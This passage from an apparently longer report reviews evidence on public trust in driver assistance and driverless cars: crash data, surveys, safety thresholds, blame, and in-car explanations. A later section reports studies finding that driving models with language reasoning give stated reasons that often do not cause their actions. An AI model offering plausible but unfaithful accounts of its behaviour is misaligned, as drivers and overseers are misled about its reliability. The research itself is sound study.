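A driverless car also has to complete the difficult parts of a trip. Waymo decides where and in what conditions its cars operate, but once a trip is under way, the car cannot hand a difficult junction over to a passenger. A driver using partial automation can take over before the junction and switch the system back on afterwards. The system's record then looks better because it leaves out some of the difficult driving.

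The technology also differs. Waymo maps each city in detail before it launches there, while Tesla sells FSD for use on roads it has not mapped this way. Teoh and colleagues warn against applying their result even to other driverless companies. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the same data. Because Cruise did not publish the mileage needed for a comparison, the researchers could not calculate whether it was safer than a human driver.

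## Whether safety evidence changes what people trust

Good safety figures can raise trust only if people hear about them and believe them. In the United States, drivers' trust has recently moved in almost the opposite direction to the crash records. The best evidence is the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*. Every summer, the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people and showed them a video explaining the levels of automation. It then asked a random selection how much they would trust each level from 2 to 5 to make a crash less likely.

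Between 2019 and 2025, trust in Level 2 automation rose and trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. People also worried less about Level 2, including about malfunctions and about relying on it too much. Yet the evidence from crash records seems stronger for Level 4. Waymo's Level 4 cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, while Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation (Level 2) prevents crashes.

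Drivers may have judged the evidence correctly. Level 5 cars do not exist, so they have no safety record. Level 4 cars operate mainly as robotaxis in a few cities, and Waymo's results are weak evidence about other companies. The growing trust in Level 2 is harder to justify from crash records, but it may come from people's own experience, since most newer cars have the functions Level 2 requires.

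The survey cannot show why trust changed. The foundation suspects the cause was news reports of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes, but it did not test this. It also kept its 2019 definitions of the levels so that the years would be comparable, although the technology has changed a lot since then. It analysed only licensed drivers who said they understood at least some things about automation, which leaves out the people most likely to be confused about what a Level 2 car can do.

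Some households took part more than once, so the foundation could compare 316 drivers' preferences in 2019 or 2020 with their preferences in 2024 or 2025. More than half of those who first preferred Level 4 or 5 had moved to a lower level, and about half of those who first preferred Level 0 or 1 had moved to a higher one. These shifts prove little by themselves, because people who start near either end of the scale have more room to move toward the middle, so random changes of mind would look similar. But random changes would not make one level more popular overall, as happened with Level 2. The share who preferred it, calculated by combining the foundation's figures, rose from 24% to about 32%, while the share who preferred Level 4 fell from 18% to about 12%.

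Drivers also seem to distinguish poorly between functions that prevent many crashes and those that prevent few. In a 2025 AAA survey, 64% of US drivers said they would definitely or probably want AEB on their next vehicle, and 59% said the same of lane keeping. In PARTS's crash data, AEB prevented 49% of the relevant crashes and lane keeping about 5%. But some people may want lane keeping for comfort.

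### Public opinion of driverless cars

In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 US adults, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, while 7% thought the driverless car was safer. More people expected widespread driverless cars to increase road casualties (34%) than to reduce them (21%).

Opinion may have started to improve since the AAA Foundation's last survey. The share of Americans who were very or somewhat enthusiastic about driverless cars was 26% in March 2025, according to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), and 32% in May 2026. Each poll had a margin of error of about four points, so the difference is only just large enough to be convincing.

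Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) found that 57% of adults across 29 countries were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. It also found that more than 93% of the variation in attitudes to AI was between people in the same country, which suggests that nationality explains little of it.

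Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 40% of people who have ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. The ride may have reassured them, but people who already felt comfortable were probably more likely to take one.

Safety figures do not address every objection to driverless cars. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that Britons' greatest fear about the cars is job losses. In a Greater London Authority survey, however, more Londoners were concerned about how the cars would handle unexpected situations (48%) and about road danger (41%) than about job losses (25%). Even people worried about danger may want to know how a car would handle a particular situation, such as a police officer directing traffic, which an average crash rate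 does not show.

In a survey published in July 2026, the research business Economist Enterprise questioned 5,135 road users and 1,022 transport professionals in ten countries, with funding from the brake maker Brembo. China Daily's *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap* (2026) reports that 94% of Chinese road users felt safe in their everyday travel, and that the gap between their confidence and the professionals' assessment was 80 percentage points. The question was about daily travel in general, so these figures don't measure over-trust in driver assistance.

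About 30% of the specialists said the leading cause of road safety problems was people misunderstanding or misusing driver assistance, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). The survey recorded their opinions and did not count crashes.

### How safe people say a machine must be

None of these polls showed people a safety figure. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China to judge a series of risks, such as one person in every 10,000 dying in traffic each year. One group judged the risks for human-driven cars and the other for self-driving cars.

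The share of people who accepted a risk rose fairly steadily each time the risk fell tenfold, so the researchers could describe each group with a straight line:

share who accept = a − b × log₁₀(risk)

The researchers then worked out the level of risk that an equal share of each group would accept, and divided the figure for human-driven cars by the figure for self-driving cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold drop in risk persuades another 20% of people, and that at any given risk the share who accept self-driving cars is 13 percentage points lower. Self-driving cars would then have to be 10^(13/20), or about 4.5, times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally acceptable. For deaths, the study found that they would have to be four to five times as safe.

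Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar ratio. They also compared the answers with the countries' actual death rates:

| Yearly risk of death in traffic | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half would accept, self-driving cars | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Half would accept, human-driven cars | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
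| Actual risk at the time | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 5,300 |

The bottom row is a good reason not to treat these answers as predictions. Most of the Koreans said they would not accept a risk one-eighth as high as the one they already faced, but people in South Korea still travel by car. The trips are useful, which people easily forget when answering a questionnaire about deaths. The ratio between the two kinds of car is more informative, because both groups were probably about equally idealistic. Still, each person judged only one kind of car, so nobody in the survey asked for one four to five times as safe as the other.

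### What happens when people hear a good figure

Liu, Wang and Vincent also ran experiments that come closer to the carmakers' assumption. In South Korea, 273 students read about a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car. Both had the average safety of all human drivers. A separate group of 120 people read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe. They all then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 10:

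| | Trust | Fear and dread | Willingness to ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human taxi driver, average safety | 6.2 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Self-driving taxi, average safety | 5.1 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Self-driving taxi, five times as safe | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

At equal safety, people trusted the machine about one point less. An earlier experiment with 292 Chinese students found the same difference. The trust gap is modest and accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The fear gap accounts for 34% in the Korean experiment.

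The figure of five times seems to have raised trust almost to the level for the human driver. So safety evidence can raise trust, at least when people read it and answer immediately. But the third group took part in a separate study, so it may have differed from the others in more than what it read. The participants in all the groups were young, and none had to get into a car.

Fear was harder to change. People who read about the safer taxi were still clearly more afraid of it than of the human driver, and in Liu and colleagues' analysis of the two average-safety taxis, fear explained about three-quarters of people's reluctance to ride. A company could therefore convince people that its car is safe without persuading them to ride in it. Londoners may be in a similar position. According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most feel uncomfortable with self-driving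 cars but tend to believe that they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

Participants in the taxi experiments were told the safety level but not who had measured it. In real life, the claim usually comes from the company selling the car. Researchers could test how much the source matters by giving different groups the same crash rate and attributing it to the carmaker, an insurer or a regulator.

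### Believing that one drives better than average

A self-driving car that is safer than the average driver may not impress people who consider themselves far better than average at driving. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, surveyed US drivers online and found that most wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they rated themselves before they would feel reasonably safe in one or buy one.

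In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) surveyed 1,745 Americans in two groups. They asked one group how much safer than an average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the other group the same question about an Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. In a second survey of 896 people, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of US drivers. At most half of them can be in the safer half, so many were overrating themselves. In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly wanted self-driving cars to be safer before they would ride in one.

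In a third study, with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues tested whether people demand so much safety from self-driving cars because they think highly of their own driving. They told half the participants that most people overrate themselves, giving driving as one example. This lowered those participants' self-ratings from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not significantly less from self-driving cars. Overall, people in the study wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

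The YouGov poll from May 2026 also suggests that people's high opinion of their own driving explains only a small part of their preference for human drivers. When YouGov asked people to compare a driverless car with one driven by an average person, 65% thought the human was safer. That share rose only to 72% when the comparison was with "a car driven by you".

One of Nees's results is also hard to explain by drivers' high opinion of their own driving. Most drivers wanted self-driving cars to be safer than themselves as a condition for even allowing the cars on public roads. Someone who thinks other people drive worse than they do should be happy for machines to replace those people, even if the machines are only slightly safer than the average driver.

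Reminding people how badly others drive may not increase trust in AI drivers much either. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analysed a 2024 Pew survey of Americans. People who were more worried about dangerous driving in their community rated AI slightly higher as a driver than their general attitude to AI would suggest. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This is a correlation in one survey, so it does not show how people would respond to a campaign about human error.

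### Is it irrational to want more than parity?

Insisting that self-driving cars be several times safer than human drivers could lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by Kalra and Groves, of RAND, that introducing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Each trip that moves to a safer driver reduces the expected number of deaths, so refusing the safer driver can seem irrational.

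But this depends on who switches. Suppose 100 drivers have 100 crashes over some period. Ten of them drink or speed and have 50 of the crashes, while the other 90 share the remaining 50, or about 0.56 each. A machine that is 30% safer than average would have 0.7 crashes per driver:

| Who switches to the machine | Total crashes |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| Everyone | 70 |
| Only the ten dangerous drivers | 57 |
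| Only the other 90 | 113 |

In this example, 90 of the 100 drivers are safer than average, and they are right to refuse a machine that is only 30% better than average. But the ten dangerous drivers probably also believe they are among the 90, so a driver's confidence is weak evidence that the driver is careful.

Lack of control is another reason to want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Drivers can slow down in heavy rain or stay at home when they are tired, whereas passengers have to accept how the car drives. This explains why people might compare a self-driving car with themselves and want it to be safer. It does not explain why people in the taxi experiments preferred a human driver, because passengers have no more control over a human taxi driver than over a self-driving car. In YouGov (2025), 78% of Americans said they would choose a taxi with a human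 driver over a driverless one if cost and convenience were equal, and 9% said they would choose the driverless one.

It also matters who bears the risk. A pedestrian gets little benefit from someone else's hands-free journey but can still be hit by the car. Human drivers' mistakes are also mostly independent, while a bad software update can put the same mistake into thousands of cars overnight. A fleet using driver assistance could therefore have the same average crash rate as human drivers but far more crashes in its worst week, so it seems reasonable to want a lower average from it.

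I think the best reply is that people doubt the data. An outside statistician corrected Tesla's "10 times safer" claim to about three times safer. Someone who expects a company to overstate safety threefold would need to hear "four or five times safer" to believe that the cars are about one and a half times safer. Participants in the experiments may have discounted the figure in this way, even though the researchers presented it as fact. If so, independent checks of safety claims could lower the level of safety people demand.

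It is sensible to want self-driving cars to be somewhat safer than the average human driver. Demanding near-perfection is much harder to defend, because people would keep dying in ordinary crashes in the meantime. Some of the resistance is probably simple fear, since people were more afraid of a self-driving taxi than a human-driven one even when they read that it was five times as safe.

Most of this debate does not apply to AEB, which backs up a human driver instead of replacing one.

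### Mistakes and blame

People react especially badly when a safety device causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe a 2003 study in which participants chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. They preferred the first, although it was almost twice as likely to go wrong. If drivers feel the same way about cars, braking hard once for no reason could damage trust in AEB more than several failures to brake, even if the failures are more dangerous.

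Seeing a machine make mistakes can also outweigh evidence that it performs well. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, participants could earn money from forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the algorithm at work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

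This finding casts some doubt on the idea that a better record leads to more trust. A system that makes half as many mistakes as a person still makes some, and a driver who sees one may remember it better than a percentage in an advertisement. But the finding may not apply to driving, which is very different from forecasting students' results, and drivers also watch lane centring work smoothly for hours.

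People may react differently when a human shares control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on the human or the machine if only that one had made a mistake, but they blamed the human more than the machine if both had.

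Many serious Level 2 crashes fit that second pattern, because the system fails to respond to something and the driver fails to step in. If the public mostly blames the driver, such crashes will damage trust in Level 2 less than robotaxi crashes damage trust in Level 4. This might help explain the trends in the AAA Foundation's survey, although other explanations, such as growing familiarity with Level 2, fit just as well.

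### What people hear before the first drive

New owners have no experience of a system, so they rely on what a salesperson, a manual or a friend tells them. *Introduction matters* (2018), by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, shows that such information can affect how people drive. Forty people drove the same automated car in a simulator after reading an introduction designed either to raise or to lower their trust. Those who read the favourable introduction watched the road less and, on average, took over more than a second later when they had to avoid an obstacle. Six of them hit it, compared with none in the other group.

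The written introduction changed how much people trusted the car, even though the car was the same. Drivers probably learn from it which situations they can leave to the system, so they decide how closely to watch before they have seen the system fail. A driver who watches less also has fewer chances to notice small errors and correct that first impression. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 40 people took part, but it is worrying that a page or so of text could affect whether a driver avoids an obstacle or hits it.

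The AAA Foundation's respondents had just watched a video about the levels, and its definition of Level 2 said that the driver must be in control at all times. Even so, 25% of drivers in 2025 were very or extremely concerned about confusion over how and when to use Level 2. Someone who has only seen an advertisement could well have a less accurate idea of what Level 2 is.

A system's name is the first thing many people learn about it. In 2019, IIHS asked about 2,000 US drivers what they thought would be safe to do with five Level 2 systems, identified only by name. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or less for each of the other names, such as "ProPILOT Assist" and "Super Cruise". Some respondents had surely heard of Autopilot in the news, so the survey measured its reputation as well as the effect of its name. Dorsch and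 Deroy found that calling AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" made little difference, so a name that suggests the car can do the driving may have more influence than general praise.

Two-thirds of the specialists in the Economist Enterprise survey thought that advertising overstated what driver assistance could do. Regulators have started to respond. In June 2026 China issued a mandatory safety standard for combined driver-assistance systems, which takes effect in January 2027. According to China Daily, the standard clarifies what the systems can and cannot do and calls for better user training.

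California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since neither system could drive without supervision. Tesla later added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, but gave Tesla time to fix the problem before suspending its licence to sell cars in the state. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension. IIHS could repeat its 2019 survey to find out whether fewer drivers now think they can take their hands off the wheel.

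## Whether explaining the system's decisions helps

A system's manual or name influences a driver's trust before the first drive. During the drive, the system can display explanations of its decisions. These could help a supervising driver more than a crash rate does, because a good explanation might reveal that the system is about to make a mistake.

Researchers often assume that explaining a system's decisions increases drivers' trust. In *Analyzing Factors Influencing Driver Willingness to Accept Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Musau, Gyimah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 US drivers and suggested that explainable AI would strengthen drivers' trust. But their method explained how a statistical model predicted the survey answers, and no driver in the study heard an explanation from a car.

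### Four kinds of explanation

| | Where it comes from | Who uses it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display of what the car has detected | The perception software, whose output appears on a screen | The driver | Continuously |
| Reason for an action | A fixed template or a language model | The driver or a passenger | Just before the action, during it or just after |
| Statement of confidence or limits | A score from the software, or a warning from the carmaker | The driver | Before the trip, or when conditions change |
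| Analysis after a crash | Investigators, who use recordings, damage and interviews | Engineers, regulators and courts | Often weeks or months later |

Suppose a driver is using partial automation on a town street at dusk when a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van. The car brakes hard but still knocks the cyclist over at walking pace.

As the light fades, a dashboard message warns that the cameras can't see well, which informs the driver of the system's limits. Ten minutes later, a cyclist appears, and the screen shows a small figure on a bicycle. This shows what the software has detected, but not whether the car is braking because of it. A second after the brakes come on, a voice gives a reason: "Braking, cyclist ahead."

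The engineers' analysis takes weeks. Suppose they replay the recording with the cyclist edited out, and the software still brakes because the van's hazard lights were flashing. The display was correct, but the spoken reason was false, though plausible. The driver may now expect the car to brake for the next cyclist, who could come out from behind a van with its hazard lights off.

Investigators may lack the data for such an analysis. Fernández Llorca et al. (2025), a group led by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder stores the car's behaviour when something such as an airbag deployment triggers it, so it may miss a light collision with a cyclist. An always-on storage system records how the driver and the driving system interact, so it may show who was in control but not why the software braked. Investigators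 often need the carmaker's help to get and interpret other data, some of which may be proprietary.

### Naming the action or the reason

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested what a car should say when it brakes by itself. They had 64 students drive a 12 km course in a simulator, where the car braked automatically if debris or a jaywalking pedestrian appeared. Just before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", a second heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

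Students who heard a reason rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable. Those who heard only the reason felt best, and those who heard both the action and the reason felt worst, perhaps because the longer message was too much to take in. Yet those who heard both kept to the road best, running over its edge 1.1 times on average, compared with 2.8 times for those who heard only "Car is braking".

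Koo and colleagues suggest that a driver who hears only what the car is doing feels that the car is in charge and becomes passive. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only one of six driving measures, running over the road edge, differed between the groups, and a difference that large would appear on at least one of six unrelated measures about 6% of the time by chance. Collisions, which the braking was meant to prevent, did not differ significantly. Drivers liked the message "Obstacle ahead" by itself, but it made no difference to their driving compared with silence.

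### When to explain

An explanation seems to raise trust only if it comes early enough. In *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues put 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car for four short drives, each with three unexpected events such as a police car approaching or a sudden change of route. The car explained its actions seven seconds beforehand on one drive, within a second afterwards on another, and not at all on another. On the remaining drive, it gave the reason and then asked for permission to act.

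In a study by Du and colleagues, people trusted the car most when it explained itself beforehand. But average trust across the drives with early and late explanations was no higher than without any explanation. Neither anxiety nor mental effort differed significantly between the drives. When the car asked for permission, people ranked it about as high for trust as the one that explained itself beforehand, but they gave it lower trust ratings and thought it less intelligent.

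Each kind of explanation was tested with a different set of events, so the events may account for some of the difference. Still, the result fits earlier studies that Du and colleagues review. In several of them, explanations given before an action raised trust or acceptance, while a 2018 study by Körber and colleagues found no significant rise when the explanation came after a request to take over.

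An emergency leaves no time for an early explanation. At 50 km/h a car covers 97 m in seven seconds, and a system that detected a danger that far ahead could slow down gently. Even a short sentence takes two or three seconds to say, which may be longer than the emergency lasts. Early explanations are therefore more useful for lane changes, roadworks and new routes than for automatic emergency braking (AEB).

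Unfortunately, emergencies are also when people agree most that they want an explanation. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) had 18 people watch 38 short driving videos and rate the need for an explanation from 1 to 10. Average ratings ranged from 2.3 to 8.2. Ratings varied least for a video of sudden braking and most for one in which a car gradually sped up.

The sample was tiny and mostly students, and the patterns were weak. Whether a video showed a near-crash accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the ratings. People whom Shen and colleagues classed as aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than cautious drivers did. No format was the favourite across all the videos, so carmakers would probably do better to let drivers choose how much explanation they get than to look for one ideal setting.

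### When the explanation is wrong

Most of these experiments used correct explanations. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the car drives well but explains itself badly. In the online study, 232 people watched videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine situations three times each, with identical driving but different explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct explanation said that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. Another version gave a cyclist as the reason, and the worst also said that the car was merging right.

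| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

In the bottom row, people lost confidence in the car's driving because of its explanations, even though the driving never changed. This may be sensible, though Kaufman and colleagues found it surprising. A car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have failed to recognise the pedestrian, and next time that could affect its braking. But if a separate program writes the explanations, a mistake in them is little evidence about how the car will brake.

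The study probably exaggerates how strongly drivers would react. Participants watched the same scene three times, which made the errors hard to miss, and they had nothing to do but watch. A driver who glances up from a phone after the car has braked may not be able to check the explanation. Every version of the scene included an explanation, so the study cannot show whether a correct explanation is better than none.

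### From trust to a correct takeover

These experiments measured quite different things:

| | Liking | Trust | Understanding | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Best with the reason alone | Higher acceptance with a reason | Not measured | Fewer road-edge errors with action and reason than with action alone |
| Du and colleagues | Higher with an early explanation than with none | Higher with an early explanation | Not measured | Participants had instructions not to take over |
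| Shen and colleagues | No favourite format overall | Some said they would feel more relaxed | Not measured | Participants only watched videos |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Lower after errors | Lower after errors | Not measured | Participants only watched videos |

In the 2018 study of takeover requests, people felt they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers better after an explanation, but their trust did not rise significantly. This could be a good result for a supervising driver, since someone who understands a system's weaknesses may have good reason not to trust it more.

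None of the four experiments tested whether an explanation helps people take over when they should and leave the system alone when they should. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a review of research on how drivers interact with automated cars, warns that drivers can rate takeover information more highly without being more aware of the situation. Here is an invented example of why a test has to count both kinds of mistake. Suppose drivers face 100 situations, and the system will fail in 10 of them:

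| | Takeovers in the 10 situations where the system fails | Takeovers in the 90 where it copes |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 | 20 |
| Reassuring explanation | 6 | 5 |
| Informative explanation | 9 | 5 |

Both explanations cut needless takeovers from 20 to 5, so a carmaker that used only a trust questionnaire might see the same improvement from each. But missed failures rise from two to four among drivers who hear the reassuring explanation and fall from two to one among those who hear the informative one.

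### Whether the stated reason caused the action

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the action. In the example of the cyclist and the van, the explanation "Braking, cyclist ahead" was plausible but not faithful.

This problem has become more important because some newer driving models contain a language model. They take in camera images, write a sentence or more of reasoning and produce a path for the car to follow. Whether the text gives the reason for the path depends on the design. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, points out that some produce both the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. Designers have a practical reason to do this, since writing out long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

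Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four openly released models. They took a model's own reasoning, changed its meaning and made the model produce a new path from the same images. For instance, they changed an instruction to nudge left into one to nudge right. Any change of wording might disturb a model slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

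effect of the meaning = (shift in path after changing the meaning) − (shift after paraphrasing)

To judge whether an effect was large, they compared it with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. They also checked how often the original path ended on the side that the text named:

| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of changing the stated decision | Path ended on the stated side |
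|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 scenes |
| ORION | 7% | None | Too few scenes to judge |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

The percentages are relative to the effect of blanking the cameras. Alpamayo-1.5's path depended most on the meaning of the text, but even there, changing the decision moved the path only about a fifth as far as removing the images did. AutoVLA and ORION were affected more by the presence of text than by its content.

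It may be safe for the text to have only a weak effect on the car's path. If the text is an instruction to speed up but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should follow the cameras. But a weaker effect also limits how well the text can explain the path.

AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 also show that text can describe a car's path accurately without affecting it much, and vice versa. AutoVLA's text named the correct side in 93% of scenes, but changing the text had little effect on the path. The scene probably determined both. The text could therefore tell a passenger where the car is going, but an engineer could not rely on it to find the cause of a mistake. Alpamayo-1.5's text had more influence on the path, yet the side it named was no more accurate than chance. Some of these mismatches may be harmless. If the researchers measured the side from the car's starting direction, a small nudge to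 the left on a right-hand bend would count as a contradiction.

Manalu and colleagues also tried something close to the engineers' replay in the cyclist example. They removed from the images the object described as important in the model's text, such as a stopped truck, and reran three of the models. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging because it shows that the text depends on the camera images. But the new path did not always match the new text. The researchers give examples of this without counting how often it happened.

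*CausalDriveBench* (2026) similarly reports that driving models produced nearly identical paths for the same scene when researchers gave them contradictory reasons, such as reasons to brake hard, turn or accelerate. This held as long as the models had either camera images or the car's recent motion to go on. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and found a tension between improving a leading driving model's reasoning and improving its driving. If that tension is common, carmakers can't expect explanations to improve automatically as cars drive better.

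None of these tests involved drivers, so the danger to drivers is inferred from two sets of results: people trust a car more when it gives a reason before acting, and that reason may not be what caused the action. A carmaker could therefore raise trust by adding fluent spoken explanations to an otherwise unchanged system, without preventing any crashes. If drivers then watched the road less, the car would become more dangerous. Kaufman and colleagues' results give only limited reassurance, because people in their study reacted to reasons that were visibly wrong, while an unfaithful reason can match everything the driver sees.

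Researchers could use a simulator to test whether explanations need to be true to improve safety. They could tell one group of drivers the real cause of each action and another group a plausible false cause, then stage a failure that only the real causes would help drivers predict. If both groups trusted the car equally but the first took over more reliably, that would be strong evidence that giving the real causes matters for safety.

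### Showing confidence and limits

A car could instead show the driver how likely it is to be wrong. Du and colleagues mention two 2013 studies, one by Beller and colleagues and one by Helldin and colleagues, in which drivers who saw how uncertain the automation was had better awareness of the situation and knew more about the system's limits. These improvements are closer to what a supervising driver needs than a higher trust score is.

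The confidence score has to match the system's accuracy, though. If a system reports 90% confidence, it should be right about nine times in ten. A neural network's score can be far too high when an object is unlike its training data, because the network may confidently put the object into a familiar category. Explanations can have the same problem. According to Fernández Llorca et al., a car that misinterprets a new type of road user may give a misleading explanation based on that mistake.

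One remedy is to show how familiar the situation is alongside the system's confidence in its prediction. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used such a display in a study of skin cancer detection. One score gave the AI's estimate that a mark on the skin was a melanoma, and another gave the reliability of that estimate, based on how closely the image resembled the training data. In one case the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11. A driving display could similarly show one score for the system's confidence that an object is a van and another for how closely the scene resembles its training data.

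Ventura and colleagues tested whether it helps to show people a model's limitations in advance. They divided 418 people in the UK into five groups. The first got little information about the AI's predictions. The second saw examples of confident predictions, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw both. The fifth saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a great deal. Everyone then judged 15 predictions, with a bonus for those who best estimated the AI's accuracy.

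Learning about the AI's limitations had small and inconsistent effects. People who learned about them judged individual predictions somewhat differently from people with little information, but their overall trust in the system did not differ significantly after the researchers adjusted for prior differences, such as a general tendency to trust. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no difference. People's trust also did not come to match the AI's accuracy better as they worked through the 15 cases.

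Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust in the predictions matched the AI's performance, while the information they were given beforehand explained about 3%. Part of this gap probably comes from how the match is calculated. If everyone gave a trust score of 70 regardless of what they saw, people who happened to see a set where the AI was right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated, and everyone else would look worse. For the trust scores themselves, the set of cases explained about 6% of the variation and the information about 5%.

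Some of this probably applies to cars. Failures are rare, so most drivers see the system work for hours after being warned about its limits. A general warning such as "the system may not detect all objects" seems unlikely to outweigh that experience. A warning given as the lane markings fade is more likely to influence drivers, because they can act on it at once and see whether it was right.

The lack of learning over 15 cases is less relevant to driving. Participants judged still images and did not find out which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from. A driver can feel lane centring drift towards the kerb and correct it. But drivers may have about as little to learn from when a failure is rare, such as not detecting a pedestrian at night, because they can use the system for years without experiencing that failure.

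### Whether good advice makes people trust the driving

A driver may ask the same voice assistant to find a restaurant, explain a warning light and say why the car is changing lanes. A good restaurant recommendation might make the driver trust the lane changes a little more. Feng argues that a shared voice and memory of past conversations make the boundaries between these functions less obvious, but treats whether trust transfers from advice to driving as a question still to be investigated.

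Kaufman and colleagues found that wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in the driving, even though the driving had not changed. This is the nearest evidence that a good restaurant tip could make people watch the road less, but it doesn't show that. The explanations were about the driving itself, and they lowered confidence rather than raising it.

A small transfer of trust from the assistant to the driving software could be reasonable, because the same company chose both and a very poor assistant might reflect a careless company. But different programs usually do the two jobs, so a language model's knowledge of a city's restaurants is no evidence that the car can detect a cyclist at dusk. Lee and See's idea of specificity applies here, because people should base their trust in each function on how well that function performs.

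Feng proposes varying the quality of the advice and the quality of the driving separately. In the simplest version, each of four groups would get either good or bad advice in a car that drives either well or badly. If people given good advice watched the road less than those given bad advice, or were slower to correct the car that drives badly, their trust in the advice would have carried over dangerously to the driving.

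A conversation can also restore trust too early. If the car makes a serious mistake and the assistant apologises and explains it well, the driver may feel reassured even though the software hasn't changed. The assistant's wording can also mislead the driver. Feng points out that a sentence such as "you can continue reading" implies something about who is responsible for the next few seconds. That sentence would be wrong in a Level 2 car, however well the car was driving.

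### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not by itself require a carmaker to tell a driver why the car braked. As Fernández Llorca et al. explain, the Act requires providers of high-risk AI to keep records, give users information and make human oversight possible. For cars, these requirements apply only once the EU writes them into the detailed rules under its vehicle approval laws.

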